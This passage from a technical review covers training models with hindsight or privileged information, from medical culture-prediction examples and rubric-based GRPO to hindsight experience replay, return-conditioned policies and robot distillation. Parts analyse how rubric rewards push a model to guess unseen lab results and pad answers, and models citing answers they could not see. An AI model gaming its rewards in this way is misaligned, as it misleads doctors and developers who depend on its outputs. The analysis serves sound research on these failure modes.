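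A small example in *PAST* (2026) shows that a teacher's performance is a poor guide to how much its student gains. A student writes a string of random bits, and a checker accepts only strings in which all the bits are the same. With ten bits, the student succeeds about once in 500 tries. The teacher has seen the last bit of the student's string and recommends that bit at every position, so when the teacher writes a string itself, it always succeeds. Before it reaches the end, the student cannot predict that bit. Averaged over the two possibilities, the teacher's advice is half zeros and half ones, which is what the student already writes, so training changes nothing.

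All of this describes where training would end with unlimited data. With a few thousand charts, each used several times, a large model may instead memorize which chart had which result. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to noise in the training updates. Suppose the model already gives a positive culture its correct probability of 30%. Each positive case then pushes its log-odds up in proportion to 0.7, and each negative case pushes them down in proportion to 0.3. The pushes cancel over the hundred cases, but none is zero, and they do not shrink as training continues. The paper argues that they accumulate into links between particular prompts and their hidden answers. Its mathematics shows that the noise persists, as it does in ordinary training on noisy labels, but not that it has to build up in this way. Support for that claim comes mostly from the paper's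 experiments, in which models began to cite a reference solution that was not in the prompt.

### Three targets for one culture

A model needs averaging to learn a base rate from individual outcomes. Averaging is a problem when the format of the answer cannot express an average.

A probability can. Suppose the question is whether the culture will be positive, the model answers with a probability $p$, and the penalty is the Brier score, the squared distance between $p$ and the outcome (1 or 0). The expected penalty is

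$$0.3(1-p)^2 + 0.7p^2,$$

which is smallest at $p = 0.3$, where it equals 0.21. Answering 0 costs 0.3 on average and answering 1 costs 0.7. So thirty labels of "yes" and seventy of "no", every one of them written with hindsight, teach the model exactly what a well-informed doctor could have said on day two. The logarithmic reward that Turtel and colleagues use in training has the same optimum. Both are *strictly proper* scoring rules, meaning that an honest probability is the only best answer.

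A narrative expresses an average only if its author states one in words. If the culture grew a resistant organism in thirty of the references and was negative in the other seventy, the trained model will report resistant growth in about 30% of its samples for each of the hundred patients, and a negative culture in the rest. These frequencies are right over many samples, but a doctor reads only one, and it states a result for a test that has no result yet. That statement would match the later lab report 58% of the time ($0.3^2 + 0.7^2$), compared with 70% for always writing "negative".

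If the model must give its single most probable answer, it always answers "negative". It is then right in 70% of cases but never warns anyone about resistance. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026), which studies systems that choose which measurement to take next, derives the general form of this limit. When a student must pick one action for a set of cases that look the same to it, its rate of agreement with a better-informed teacher cannot exceed the share of those cases in which the teacher takes its most common action.

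With a rubric, the incentive is different again. Let a criterion pay $a$ points for naming the resistant organism when the culture turns out positive, and let another take away $b$ points for naming it when the culture does not. Naming it is worth

$$0.3a - 0.7b$$

on average, compared with staying silent. Reinforcement learning does not reproduce frequencies as SFT does. It moves towards whichever answer scores higher, so the model ends up naming the organism in nearly all of its answers if $0.3a > 0.7b$, and in almost none if the inequality goes the other way. With $a = 4$, any penalty below about 1.7 points rewards the guess. With no penalty, guessing always pays, however unlikely the organism.

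Suppose a culture has probability $q$ of being positive, and the model gains $a$ points for naming the organism if it is positive and loses $b$ points if it is not. Naming the organism then raises the model's expected score when $q > b/(a+b)$. To keep the model from naming it until it is 90% sure, the penalty has to be nine times the reward. In CLR-voyance, a single criterion can take away at most 10 points, so against a reward of 4 points, that penalty would discourage guesses only when the chance of a positive culture is below 71%.

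In practice, $b$ may often be zero by accident. An oracle that reads about a resistant organism has an obvious criterion to write, but one that reads about a negative culture has nothing in the record to prompt a criterion such as "does not claim that the organism is resistant". The rubrics for the thirty positive cases would then reward the guess, and those for the seventy negative cases would not penalize it. A reviewer who looked at one rubric at a time could approve all hundred without noticing that seventy lack this criterion.

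### A criterion that no answer can honestly meet

An impossible criterion does less harm under GRPO than an impossible sentence does under SFT, at least initially. Split answer $i$'s points into $s_i$ for the criteria it could reasonably meet and $w c_i$ for the impossible one, where $c_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it anyway, and let $W$ be the total of all positive points. Without the division by the group's spread, the advantage is

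$$A_i = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{W} + \frac{w\,(c_i - \bar c)}{W},$$

where bars are averages over the group. If no sample names the organism, every $c_i$ is zero and the second term vanishes. The criterion still sits in the denominator, so it makes the remaining differences a little smaller, and in the standard version of GRPO even that effect cancels. An unreachable criterion, in short, lowers the reported score without changing which answers the training favors.

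Now suppose one answer in a group of eight names the organism by luck. In the rubric from the invented case, the two fair criteria are worth 5 and 3 points, and the hindsight criterion is worth 4. If all eight answers meet both fair criteria, the lucky one scores 12/12 and the rest score 8/12. The lucky answer's advantage is +0.29, and each of the others gets −0.04. GRPO applies the +0.29 to every token of the lucky answer, so it also reinforces whatever reasoning led to the guess.

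Dividing by the group's spread makes the problem worse. If one of the eight answers meets a criterion by luck and they otherwise score the same, that answer gets an advantage of $\sqrt{7}$, about 2.6, whether the criterion is worth four points or a tenth of a point. Lowering the weight of a doubtful criterion therefore doesn't help when the answers are otherwise equally good.

How fast the model changes depends on how often it already guesses. If a share $g$ of its answers name the organism, the average push in the plain version is proportional to $g(1-g)(0.3a - 0.7b)$. A model that never guesses gets no push, because GRPO can only reinforce answers the model has sampled. A model that guesses occasionally changes slowly at first, then faster. When nearly every answer contains the guess, the criterion cancels out again and shows up only as a higher score.

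The same arithmetic favors long answers. Suppose a rubric gives points for mentioning a later finding and deducts none for mentioning things that did not happen. A possibility with a 5% chance of appearing in the rubric then adds 0.05 times its points to the expected score, and even one with a 1% chance adds a little. The answer with the highest expected score lists every complication, test and organism that the oracle might have read about, until it reaches a length limit or a criterion that penalizes padding. Such a list is more honest than a bare assertion, and part of it may be useful on a hospital ward, but it hides the one likely danger among twenty remote ones. The long answers of CLR-voyance fit this pattern, though rubrics written without hindsight might have produced them too.

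### Privileged information as a way to learn faster

Older work is more encouraging about information that is available only during training. In 2009, Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist described *learning using privileged information*. Instead of the usual pairs $(x, y)$, their classifier learns from triplets $(x, x^*, y)$, where $x^*$ is extra information about each training example. It still has to classify new examples from $x$ alone. In some of the original illustrations of the method, $x^*$ came from after the time of prediction. Gavrilov (2012), in *SVM+*, a set of slides on the 2009 paper, lists one in which $y$ is the outcome of a treatment after a year, $x$ is the patient's current symptoms, and $x^*$ is how the symptoms developed in the months between.

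Targets that depend on facts a model cannot see may help it learn from fewer examples. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, explain this with the support vector machine, a method that draws a boundary between two classes. If some function in the allowed set separates the training examples perfectly, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\ell$, where $\ell$ is the number of examples. If the classes overlap, it shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. Reaching the same bound takes about 320 examples in the first case and 100,000 in the second.

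In the overlapping case, the method also has to estimate a *slack* for each example, which measures how far the example falls on the wrong side of where it should be. *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information* (2014) describes slacks as marking which examples are easy and which are hard. An oracle that supplied the true slacks would restore the fast rate, but real teachers don't know them, so the method estimates them from $x^*$. Suppose a classifier predicts positive cultures from charts, and a later note says that the lab mixed up one patient's sample. The note lets the method treat that patient as an exception, when it might otherwise bend the classifier's boundary to fit a false label. The finished classifier uses only the chart, whether or not the note was available in training.

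In Vapnik's scheme, the future changes how much each example counts or which features the learner looks for, but it never becomes part of the answer. A hindsight reference that mentions a culture result puts the future into $y$ itself, and the faster-rate result doesn't cover this case.

The faster rate also requires that the functions predicting slack from $x^*$ come from a small class and predict it well. *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM* (2023) summarizes the 2009 result as applying when that class is low-dimensional, and a week of hospital notes does not obviously fit that condition. Vapnik and Izmailov's second mechanism, which transfers a rule from the privileged data to the ordinary inputs, further assumes that the privileged information originates in those inputs. Their example is a pathologist's report on a biopsy image, and they note in a footnote that a rule built from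 the reports cannot beat the best possible rule for images, because all the information comes from the image. The assumption fails for a lab result that arrives two days after the chart ends. Their transfer method also replaces each privileged feature with its expected value given $x$, so the student again gets the average over futures.

It is doubtful that the speed-up occurs in practice. In *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) reran a well-known simulation in which the privileged information was each example's exact distance from the true boundary, which is about as helpful as possible. It raised accuracy from 87% to 95% with 200 training examples, by one percentage point with 1,000, and not at all with 2,000. This pattern fits the claim that privileged information speeds up learning. But on four real datasets,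 from e-commerce, healthcare and aeronautics, the leading methods did no better than a model without the privileged information. In some earlier experiments, training the ordinary model for longer, or replacing the privileged information with a constant, produced the same gains.

### Using the future to resolve ambiguity

A fact can be absent from the visible past, or present but hard to find. Hossain and colleagues point out that their setting is the second kind. A mathematics problem determines its solution, so a capable enough student could work out what the teacher was shown. The mutual information given the full problem is therefore zero, even if a weak student does badly at first.

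Hindsight can still be useful in open-ended questions. An oracle that knows the organism was resistant may go back to the chart and notice the week in another hospital, which it would otherwise have missed. A better reader could have pointed to that week on day two without hindsight, so a student can learn to look for such things. But if the oracle mentions the hospital stay only in the thirty positive cases, the mention itself depends on the future, and the student will learn to bring it up 30% of the time.

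In *Regret Pre-training*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) apply the argument from ambiguity to ordinary text. A reader often understands an unclear word only after reading on, while a language model in pretraining predicts each token from the preceding ones alone. The researchers run the same model twice at each step, once normally and once with access to later tokens, and add a loss term that pulls the normal predictions towards the better-informed ones. In one version, the better-informed run sees one extra token, and in the other it sees the rest of the document except the target.

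By the averaging result, a perfect teacher of this kind would train the model towards the same target as normal pretraining. Its predictions, averaged over all the ways a text might continue, are the probabilities of the next token given the past. The teacher could still speed up learning, because a spread of probabilities is a less noisy target than the one token that happened to come next.

After 4 billion tokens of training, average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 30.2% for the normal model, 32.2% with the one-token teacher and 33.9% with the whole-document teacher. These gains are weak evidence, because on several of the benchmarks all three models score about as well as random guessing. Roughly half of the larger gain comes from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, where the normal model scored 42.9%, which is below chance, and the best model scored 61.0%. A model can gain many points on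 such questions just by changing how often it answers yes. Each training step with a teacher also took 1.8 to 2.0 times as long, so the normal model could have trained on nearly twice as much text in the same time. Zhao and colleagues do not report that comparison.

The design also has a flaw. In the equations, the one extra token the first teacher sees is the token it has to predict. The second teacher hides the target only from the position that predicts it, so other positions can still read the target and pass it to that position through later layers. If a teacher copies the target, the new loss term duplicates the ordinary loss.

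Measurements on diffusion language models show how large the effect of missing context can be. These models fill in masked positions in order of confidence rather than from left to right. *Match the Canvas, Not Just the Answer* (2026) took tokens that such a model predicted correctly in grade-school mathematics problems and hid the part of the reference that had appeared one step earlier. Of those predictions, 37.3% became wrong, and the average loss rose by 0.84 nats. Standard fine-tuning for these models masks tokens at random, so it can hide the same context and then penalize the model for uncertainty that normal decoding would have resolved before the model had to choose the token. Random masking can also reveal a later token too soon. In a separate test on wrong predictions, revealing one such token early corrected 51.2% of them, which would hide mistakes that the model still makes in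 use. Both tests selected predictions for being right or wrong, so some would probably have flipped after any disturbance. Still, the average changes in loss are larger than the 0.61 nats in the culture example.

Putting future information into the target can also clearly help when the student has that information too. In *d-OPD*, Liu, Hu and Han (2026) train a diffusion model to imitate an ordinary left-to-right model. The student can see some tokens to the right of the gap, which the teacher cannot, so they reweight the teacher's predictions by how well each candidate fits those tokens. In a controlled test where they could compute the ideal target exactly, this cut the average mismatch by 71.9%, and benchmark averages rose by up to 4.0 points over the uncorrected method. The target needs to depend on the same information as the student, whether that means taking knowledge away from the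 teacher or adding it.

### Training on facts the model does not know

Research on hallucination has studied a related problem, in which the reference contains something true that the model never learned in pretraining. Two findings from 2024 shaped that work. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found that hallucination increases as fine-tuning data contain more new facts. Katie Kang and colleagues found that when a fine-tuned model is given a question it cannot answer, it imitates the responses that went with unfamiliar examples in training, as *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarizes. For references written with hindsight, the second finding suggests that a model whose unfamiliar training examples come with confident lab results should produce confident lab results for new patients, and that references admitting uncertainty should teach it to admit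 uncertainty.

Later work has changed the explanation of the first finding. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not, then tested it on other facts it had known beforehand. Accuracy on those peaked at 93% and fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. The drop could have occurred because training taught the model to answer regardless of what it knew, or because new facts overwrote similar old ones. To test these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues trained on made-up facts about entities with either realistic names or random identifiers. Facts about realistic names caused forgetting that grew with the number of facts, while a million facts about random identifiers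 caused almost none, which points to interference between similar facts. Keeping the model's output distribution close to that of an earlier snapshot cut the loss from about 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all of the new facts.

This remedy may not help much with the culture result. Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if the model used to get it right, so they measured forgetting. A model that states a lab result it cannot see for a new patient has not forgotten anything, so their evidence against the habit of always answering does not rule out that habit as a cause here. A model can also store a country's capital and reuse it, whereas one patient's culture result helps with the next patient only as evidence of how often such results occur.

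Changing the reference answers is closer to what hindsight supervision needs. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split reference answers into separate claims, tested the untuned model on each one, and had another model rewrite the answers without the claims the untuned model could not reliably recall. About 79% of the factual claims remained. When the fine-tuned model then wrote 500 short biographies, evidence supported 56.2% of its claims, compared with 36.0% after training on the normal references. However, refusals rose from 4 to 252, and the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Becker and colleagues describe the gain as a more conservative policy rather than better knowledge. A similar filter for hospital references would test each claim against the chart instead of the model's memory, and it could well make the model more reluctant to commit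 itself too.

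## Hindsight in reinforcement learning and imitation learning

Researchers who train robots and game-playing programs have used hindsight for years. They can often tell exactly when it misleads an agent, because the agent acts and collects rewards, and learning the wrong thing lowers its score. They have used later events to change an agent's goal, choose which behavior it copies, decide which of its actions deserve credit, and inform its teacher.

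### Replaying a miss as a hit

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a hockey player whose shot misses the net to the right. A standard learning algorithm receives no reward for the shot and learns little or nothing from it. But the shot would have scored if the net had been further right, so it is a good example of how to hit that spot.

Hindsight Experience Replay (HER) works for agents that take a goal as part of their input. After each attempt, the algorithm stores every step with its original goal and again with a goal that the agent did reach, such as its final position. It recomputes the reward for the new goal and trains on both copies. In one test, the agent flips one bit at a time in a row of bits to match a target, and gets no sign of progress until the whole row matches. A standard algorithm solved this for rows of up to 13 bits without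 HER and up to 50 with it.

Andrychowicz and colleagues justify the relabeling by noting that the goal influences what the agent does but not how the environment responds. This is true of a goal set in advance, but a goal chosen afterwards depends on the result, so it also contains information about luck.

*USHER* (Schramm, Deng and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a grid where the short route crosses a spot that stops the robot 75% of the time. Suppose the robot takes this route to a goal G 100 times, reaching G 25 times and breaking down 75 times. HER then replays each crossing once, keeping the original goal in a fifth of cases (a common ratio) and substituting the robot's final position in the rest. On average, the 20 replays with the original goal contain 5 successes and 15 breakdowns. The other 80 contain 20 successes, whose new goal is again G, and 60 breakdowns, whose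 new goal is the spot where the robot stopped. The replays with goal G therefore contain 25 successes and 15 breakdowns, a 62.5% success rate for a route that works 25% of the time. Schramm and colleagues say that this leads HER to "run red lights" and call it survivorship bias.

Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, prove that HER is unbiased in deterministic environments where the agent can reach every goal from every starting point. In such environments, an action that led somewhere once will lead there again from the same state. To show how randomness can bias HER, they add an action that sends the agent to a random place and freezes it there. HER learns to choose this action every time, because relabeling turns wherever the agent lands into the goal.

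An early repair, *ARCHER* (2018), gives relabeled steps different rewards from real ones. It traces the bias to the assumption that the agent would have acted the same way under the new goal, which is a separate problem from luck. Schramm and colleagues correct for luck directly by weighting each replayed step. Let $f(g \mid s,a)$ be the probability that relabeling will pick goal $g$ after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $f(g \mid s')$ be the same probability once the next state $s'$ is known. Leaving out some of their notation, the weight is

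$$W = \frac{f(g \mid s,a)}{\alpha f(g \mid s,a) + (1-\alpha) f(g \mid s')},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the substituted goals that the algorithm draws at random, without looking at what happened.

The random goals are essential because relabeling never pairs breakdowns with G. If all the goals came from relabeling, the formula would correctly give successful crossings a weight of 0.25, but no weight could make up for the missing breakdowns. Random goals sometimes pair a breakdown with G, and those rare pairs get a weight of $1/\alpha$, or 100 at the paper's setting of 0.01. Weights that large make training erratic, so Schramm and colleagues cap them. They got the best performance with weights between about 0.77 and 1.3, but they call the bias from capping negligible only once the upper limit exceeds 2, so in practice they accept some bias in exchange for stable training.

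Blier and Ollivier avoid the bias by drawing goals independently of the outcome and calculating the reward term exactly, so the agent does not have to reach a goal by chance to learn from it. Their method stays unbiased when outcomes are partly random, but its updates are noisier than HER's, and it learns less efficiently in deterministic environments.

### Asking for a high score

An episode's *return* is the total reward it earns. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed upside-down reinforcement learning in 2019, and Lili Chen and colleagues introduced the Decision Transformer in 2021. Both methods train a model to predict each action from the situation and the return that followed. To use the model, a developer enters a high return, and the model produces the action that usually preceded such a return in that situation.

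*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) shows how this can fail. Suppose one action gives a reward of 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing, while another always gives 10. Every episode with a reward of 100 came from the first action, so a model asked for 100 always chooses that action and gets 1 on average. If the developer had asked for 10, the model would have chosen the second action and received 10 each time.

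The gambling task of Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, offers three actions, and the training data contain each equally often. The safe action always pays 1. One gamble pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5, and the other gamble never pays exactly 1. Among the episodes that earned 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took the first gamble. A model that copies them earns

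$$\tfrac{2}{3}(1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

on average, when it could have had 1. More data will not help, because the model has already learned the correct proportions. It has learned how often winners gambled, and a good decision depends on how often gamblers win.

The same thing happens in games. Paster and colleagues trained models on Connect Four games against an opponent that played perfectly, except that it had a 20% chance of failing to play in the rightmost column. Half of the training games came from a player who always played in that column. Among the wins, this reckless strategy looks like a quick way to win. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, the return-conditioned model won at most 57% of its games, and training on twenty times as much data made no difference.

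CLR-voyance's patient filter is much like these methods, because keeping only the patients who did well conditions the whole dataset on a high return.

The repair by Paster and colleagues, called ESPER, replaces the return each episode earned with the average return for that kind of behavior. It first sorts episodes into clusters, with two competing aims. A cluster should help to predict what the agent did, but it should not help a second network to predict how the environment responded. In the gambling task, this puts episodes with the same action together, whether they won or lost. ESPER then labels each episode with its cluster's average return and trains the policy on those labels. The first gamble now carries the label −2.5 even in episodes where it paid off, so a request for 1 leads to the safe action. ESPER scored the full 1.0 on the gambling task and won 81% of its 2048 games. In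 Connect Four, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, it scored 0.99. (The paper is inconsistent about the return-conditioned model there. A table gives it 0.80, while the text says that it cannot exceed 0.2.)

Yang and colleagues state the principle as a constraint. Let $z$ be whatever the policy learns about the future in training, let $\tau$ be the history up to the current state $s_t$, and let $a_t$ be the action. They require

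$$I(r_t; z \mid \tau, s_t, a_t) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad I(s_{t+1}; z \mid \tau, s_t, a_t) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, $r_t$ is the immediate reward and $s_{t+1}$ is the next state. So $z$ may reveal what the agent will go on to do, but once the history and the action are known, it may not help to predict how the world responds. To use the policy, the method samples many values of $z$, estimates the average return for each, and picks the best.

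Yang and colleagues compare this with a common alternative, which penalizes the total amount of future information in $z$. A strong penalty removes useful information about the agent's own behavior, while a weak one leaves in information about luck. They also criticize ESPER for ignoring randomness in rewards and for merging different behaviors that happen to have the same average return. Paster and colleagues later acknowledged that Yang's team had found an error in the theory behind ESPER. The guarantee requires the cluster to be uninformative given the entire history, but Paster's team had originally conditioned on only the latest state and action.

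### Giving credit after the fact

A return-conditioned policy goes wrong because it copies the probability of an action given a good result. In 2019, Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues found a better use for that probability. Their method, *hindsight credit assignment*, trains a model to estimate

$$h(a \mid s, u) = P(\text{the agent took } a \mid \text{state } s, \text{ later outcome } u),$$

and compares it with $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability that the agent would take the action without knowing the outcome. The ratio $h/\pi$ is above 1 if the outcome makes the action look more likely, and exactly 1 if the two are unrelated. Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, prove that the value of an action is

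$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k\, \frac{h_k(a \mid s, R_{t+k})}{\pi(a \mid s)}\, R_{t+k}\right],$$

where $R_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps later, $h_k$ is the hindsight probability for that delay, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards.

In the 1% gamble, suppose the agent chooses each action half the time. A payout of 100 then occurs in 0.5% of episodes, always after the gamble, so $h = 1$ and the ratio is 2. The gamble's value is $0.005 \times 2 \times 100 = 1$. The payout of 10 occurs in half the episodes, always after the sure thing, so its value is $0.5 \times 2 \times 10 = 10$. The formula gives both averages correctly because it weights the lucky payout by how often it happens.

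Harutyunyan and colleagues originally used later states as the outcome $u$. In 2023, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues showed that this can leave the method no better than REINFORCE, the basic algorithm that credits each action the agent took with everything that followed. If the later state records the action, the hindsight model identifies that action with certainty and gives no information about alternatives. Meulemans and colleagues therefore used later rewards as the outcome, in a method called COCOA.

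Ramesh and colleagues found that COCOA still credits each action in full with the reward that arrives immediately after it, even if the two are unrelated. Their test task was modeled on taking an umbrella in the morning and staying dry in the afternoon. Only the first of 50 steps matters, and random rewards at the other steps are several times larger than the one that counts. Their version, R-HCA, applies the hindsight ratio to immediate rewards as well, and it learned the right first action much faster even when both methods had perfect hindsight models. In a separate one-step test, the variance of its updates was 0.11, against 5.99 for COCOA. They prove that R-HCA is never noisier than COCOA in one-step problems or when the only reward comes at the end, but they construct another case where COCOA does better.

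The hindsight model is hard to learn because it has to keep changing along with the policy. Ramesh and colleagues also find ordinary methods preferable when useful feedback arrives soon after an action.

*Counterfactual credit assignment*, which Thomas Mesnard and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses hindsight to estimate how lucky an episode was. Suppose a good action adds 1 point to the return, while the weather adds or subtracts 10. A learner that compares each return with the overall average mostly reacts to the weather. If it instead compares the return with the average for days with the same weather, the effect of the action stands out. With $G$ for the return and $\Phi$ for the hindsight variable, here the weather, the learner follows

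$$\nabla \log \pi(A \mid S)\,\big(G - V(S, \Phi)\big),$$

where $V(S,\Phi)$ is the average return for that state and that weather.

This is safe only if $\Phi$ is independent of the action given the state. In that case the subtracted term averages to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(S,\Phi) \mid S\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(A \mid S) \mid S\big] = 0,$$

because the probabilities of the actions always sum to one. The subtraction removes noise without changing the direction of learning on average. But if $\Phi$ contained the return itself, then $V$ would equal $G$ and the learner would get no signal at all. Anything the action influences can absorb some of the credit that the action deserves.

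Training from old records satisfies this rule automatically, as long as $A$ is the model's answer. The woman's culture result was fixed long before any model saw her chart, so the model's answer could not have affected it. GRPO removes some of the luck in her case in much the same way when it subtracts the average score of several answers about the same patient. The rule fails for the hospital team's actions, because their choice of drug did affect what happened next.

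### Teachers who never need to look

A robot must choose between two doors. One gains it 10 points and the other loses it 10. A sign around the corner shows which door is the good one, but visiting it carries a 1-point penalty. A teacher who already knows the right door goes straight to it every time. A student that copies the teacher also goes straight to a door, but has to guess, so it averages 0. The student would have scored 9 by reading the sign first, but none of the teacher's demonstrations include that step.

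Luca Weihs and colleagues named this the *imitation gap* in 2021. When the teacher's actions depend on facts hidden from the student, the student learns an average of those actions. That average leaves out the step that would have revealed the hidden fact, because the teacher never needed it. A reference answer can have the same gap. An oracle that has read the woman's culture result doesn't need to ask the lab for an early report, so it may never recommend asking, even though that could be the most useful thing to do on the evening of day two. Removing every mention of the result from the reference would not add the missing recommendation.

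Three methods help a student learn from a teacher that has information the student lacks, and all of them require an environment in which the student can act and see the result. Weihs and colleagues reduce the weight on imitation wherever the student cannot reproduce the teacher's choices, and let it learn from rewards there instead. Andrew Warrington and colleagues (2021) train the teacher to behave in ways that work well when the student copies them. Gokul Swamy and colleagues (2022) studied tasks in which the student gradually discovers what the teacher knew, for instance by trying a door and finding it locked. They showed that the student can catch up if it acts for itself and the teacher then advises it on the situations it reaches, whereas copying recorded demonstrations can leave it repeating its own early mistakes.

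### Robots taught with future video

Three robotics papers from 2026 give a teacher the later frames of a recorded demonstration while the student sees only the current ones. The setup resembles hindsight supervision of a language model, except that the person who chose the demonstrated actions could not see the future. The recording therefore includes any pauses that person made to check something. The teacher uses the later frames to explain or predict the demonstrated actions, not to replace them with better-informed ones.

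All three papers build on Fast-WAM, a model that learns to predict both video and robot actions but generates no video when controlling a robot. *Privileged Foresight Distillation* (Fang, Chen and Cai, 2026) runs the same network twice on each training example, once with access to the later frames and once without. It trains a small add-on to predict the difference between the two outputs, using only information from the run without later frames. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with household objects, this raised the success rate from 96.95% to 98.10%. The lower figure comes from the paper's own retraining of Fast-WAM. Fast-WAM's developers had reported 97.60%, and the improvement over that result is 0.5 percentage points.

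They also tested whether the content of the later frames mattered by giving the teacher frames from an unrelated episode. Success fell to 96.62%, slightly below the baseline. Further training without any teacher gave 96.70%. Fang and colleagues conclude that the teacher supplies something that direct training on the actions cannot. This seems too strong because, as with *Regret Pre-training*, an accurate teacher can speed up learning but does not change its target. It is also unclear how accurate this teacher is, because none of the paper's losses trains the run with later frames to predict the demonstrated actions. Frames from the wrong episode may therefore do harm as well as remove information.

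Phuong, Li and Wang (2026), in *HINT-WAM*, do train their teacher to predict those actions, and ran the same check on 90 harder tasks with 50 trials each:

| Training | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 78.88 |
| Further imitation, no teacher | 71.56 |
| Teacher sees another episode's future | 80.28 |
| Teacher sees the true future | 85.18 |

Using the future from the wrong episode removed 4.9 of the 6.3 points gained over fine-tuning. This is the best evidence of the three that the future itself helped. However, the method did not improve every task, and its small lead over the original model on a second benchmark was within the noise.

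Phuong and colleagues also had to decide how the student should handle futures it cannot distinguish. Robot actions are continuous, so a student trained on squared error moves to the middle of the teacher's choices. If the teacher reaches left of an obstacle half the time and right the other half, the student drives into it. They use the *energy score* instead. For a teacher action $y$ and two independent student samples $X$ and $X'$, it is

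$$\mathbb{E}\lVert X-y\rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert,$$

and lower is better. Put the teacher's two choices at −1 and +1. A student that always picks 0 scores 1, and so does one that always picks +1. A student that splits its samples evenly between −1 and +1 scores $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. On the robot tasks, the energy score reached 85.18%, while matching the teacher with a squared error reached 79.02%, about the same as having no teacher.

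In a toy version with a hidden variable, a student trained with squared error succeeded 0% of the time, and one trained with the energy score succeeded 92% of the time. The test counted a sample as a success if it was close to the correct action for either value of the hidden variable. If only the action for the true value counted, the energy-score student would be right about half as often. Accepting either action makes sense for an obstacle that a robot can pass on either side, but not for a culture result, where one of the two possible statements is false.

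*Hindsight Self-Distillation* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on keeping the future out of the student's input. The teacher and student share a network and run in the same pass, so information could leak between them. An attention mask, which controls what each part of the network can read, prevents this. The student's part can read only itself and the current images, and the current images can read only one another. Without the second restriction, the current images could pick up information from later frames and pass it to the student, much as in the flawed design of *Regret Pre-training*. With both restrictions, swapping in a different future leaves the student's output exactly the same for any fixed set of weights.

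They also split the difference between teacher and student into three parts. Write $C$ for everything available at the current moment, $F$ for the later frames, $G$ for the student's compressed summary of $C$, and $A$ for the teacher's action. The average KL divergence from teacher to student is

$$I(A; F \mid C) + I(A; C \mid G) + \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(A \mid G)\,\|\,\pi_S(A \mid G)\big),$$

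where $\pi_S$ is the student. The opening term is the same irreducible gap that any student faces when its teacher sees the future. The middle term is what the student threw away when it summarized the current images, and the last is ordinary error.

Hindsight Self-Distillation scored 98.50% on LIBERO, against 97.05% for a student trained alone. On a harder set of 10,030 variations, it scored 63.71% against 53.48%. When He and colleagues kept the teacher in the shared network but removed both losses that pull the student towards it, the score was still 62.83%, so most of the ten-point improvement did not come from copying the teacher. Training the network to predict actions from fuller information apparently improved the parts that the student also uses. The researchers did not test a teacher given the future from a different episode, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training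 signal rather than the hindsight itself. On a physical robot, the method succeeded in 45 of 120 trials and Fast-WAM in 29.

### What carries over to written references

Some of these repairs require only records. The random goals in *USHER* correspond to questions chosen without looking at what happened. If a developer asks about changing antibiotics on every chart with a persistent fever, including those where the team changed nothing, the question no longer reveals the answer. The attention mask corresponds to building the visible past in a step that has no access to later events. This keeps later events out of the prompt, but an oracle can still put the culture result into the reference answer.

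The constraint from *Dichotomy of Control*, applied to a reference answer, is almost the same as the mutual-information test of answerability, except that it takes the team's treatment as given. The reference may therefore reveal which drug the team chose but not what the lab found next. Limiting how *much* of the future the oracle may use would be a poor substitute, because a single word can reveal the result.

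The wrong-episode test is also easy to copy. An oracle could write rubrics for one patient using the later record of another patient with a similar chart. If a model trained on those rubrics did as well as one trained on rubrics from the patients' own records, the true outcomes could not be the source of the benefit. If it did worse, the reason might only be that the mismatched rubrics were bad, as the result from Fang and colleagues suggests. The test therefore works best with a further comparison to rubrics written from the visible past alone.

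ESPER's averages are harder to obtain. They require many similar patients who received different treatments and whose charts give the reason for each choice. Doctors often give stronger drugs to patients who look sicker in ways that nobody writes down. Averaging would then make the stronger drug look worse than it is, however many records the developer had. Repeated randomized trials would solve this, but a hospital archive seldom contains them. Hindsight credit assignment has a related difficulty because it needs the probability of each action at the time, and the archive records only what the team did.

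The imitation gap is the hardest of these problems to solve without a simulator. If the model recommends an early call to the lab and the team never made one, the record cannot show what the lab would have said. A rubric can still award points for the call, as the invented rubric did with its 3-point criterion, but someone has to think to include that criterion, and an oracle that already has the result has little reason to.

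## Experiments in which a language model's teacher sees the answer or the aftermath

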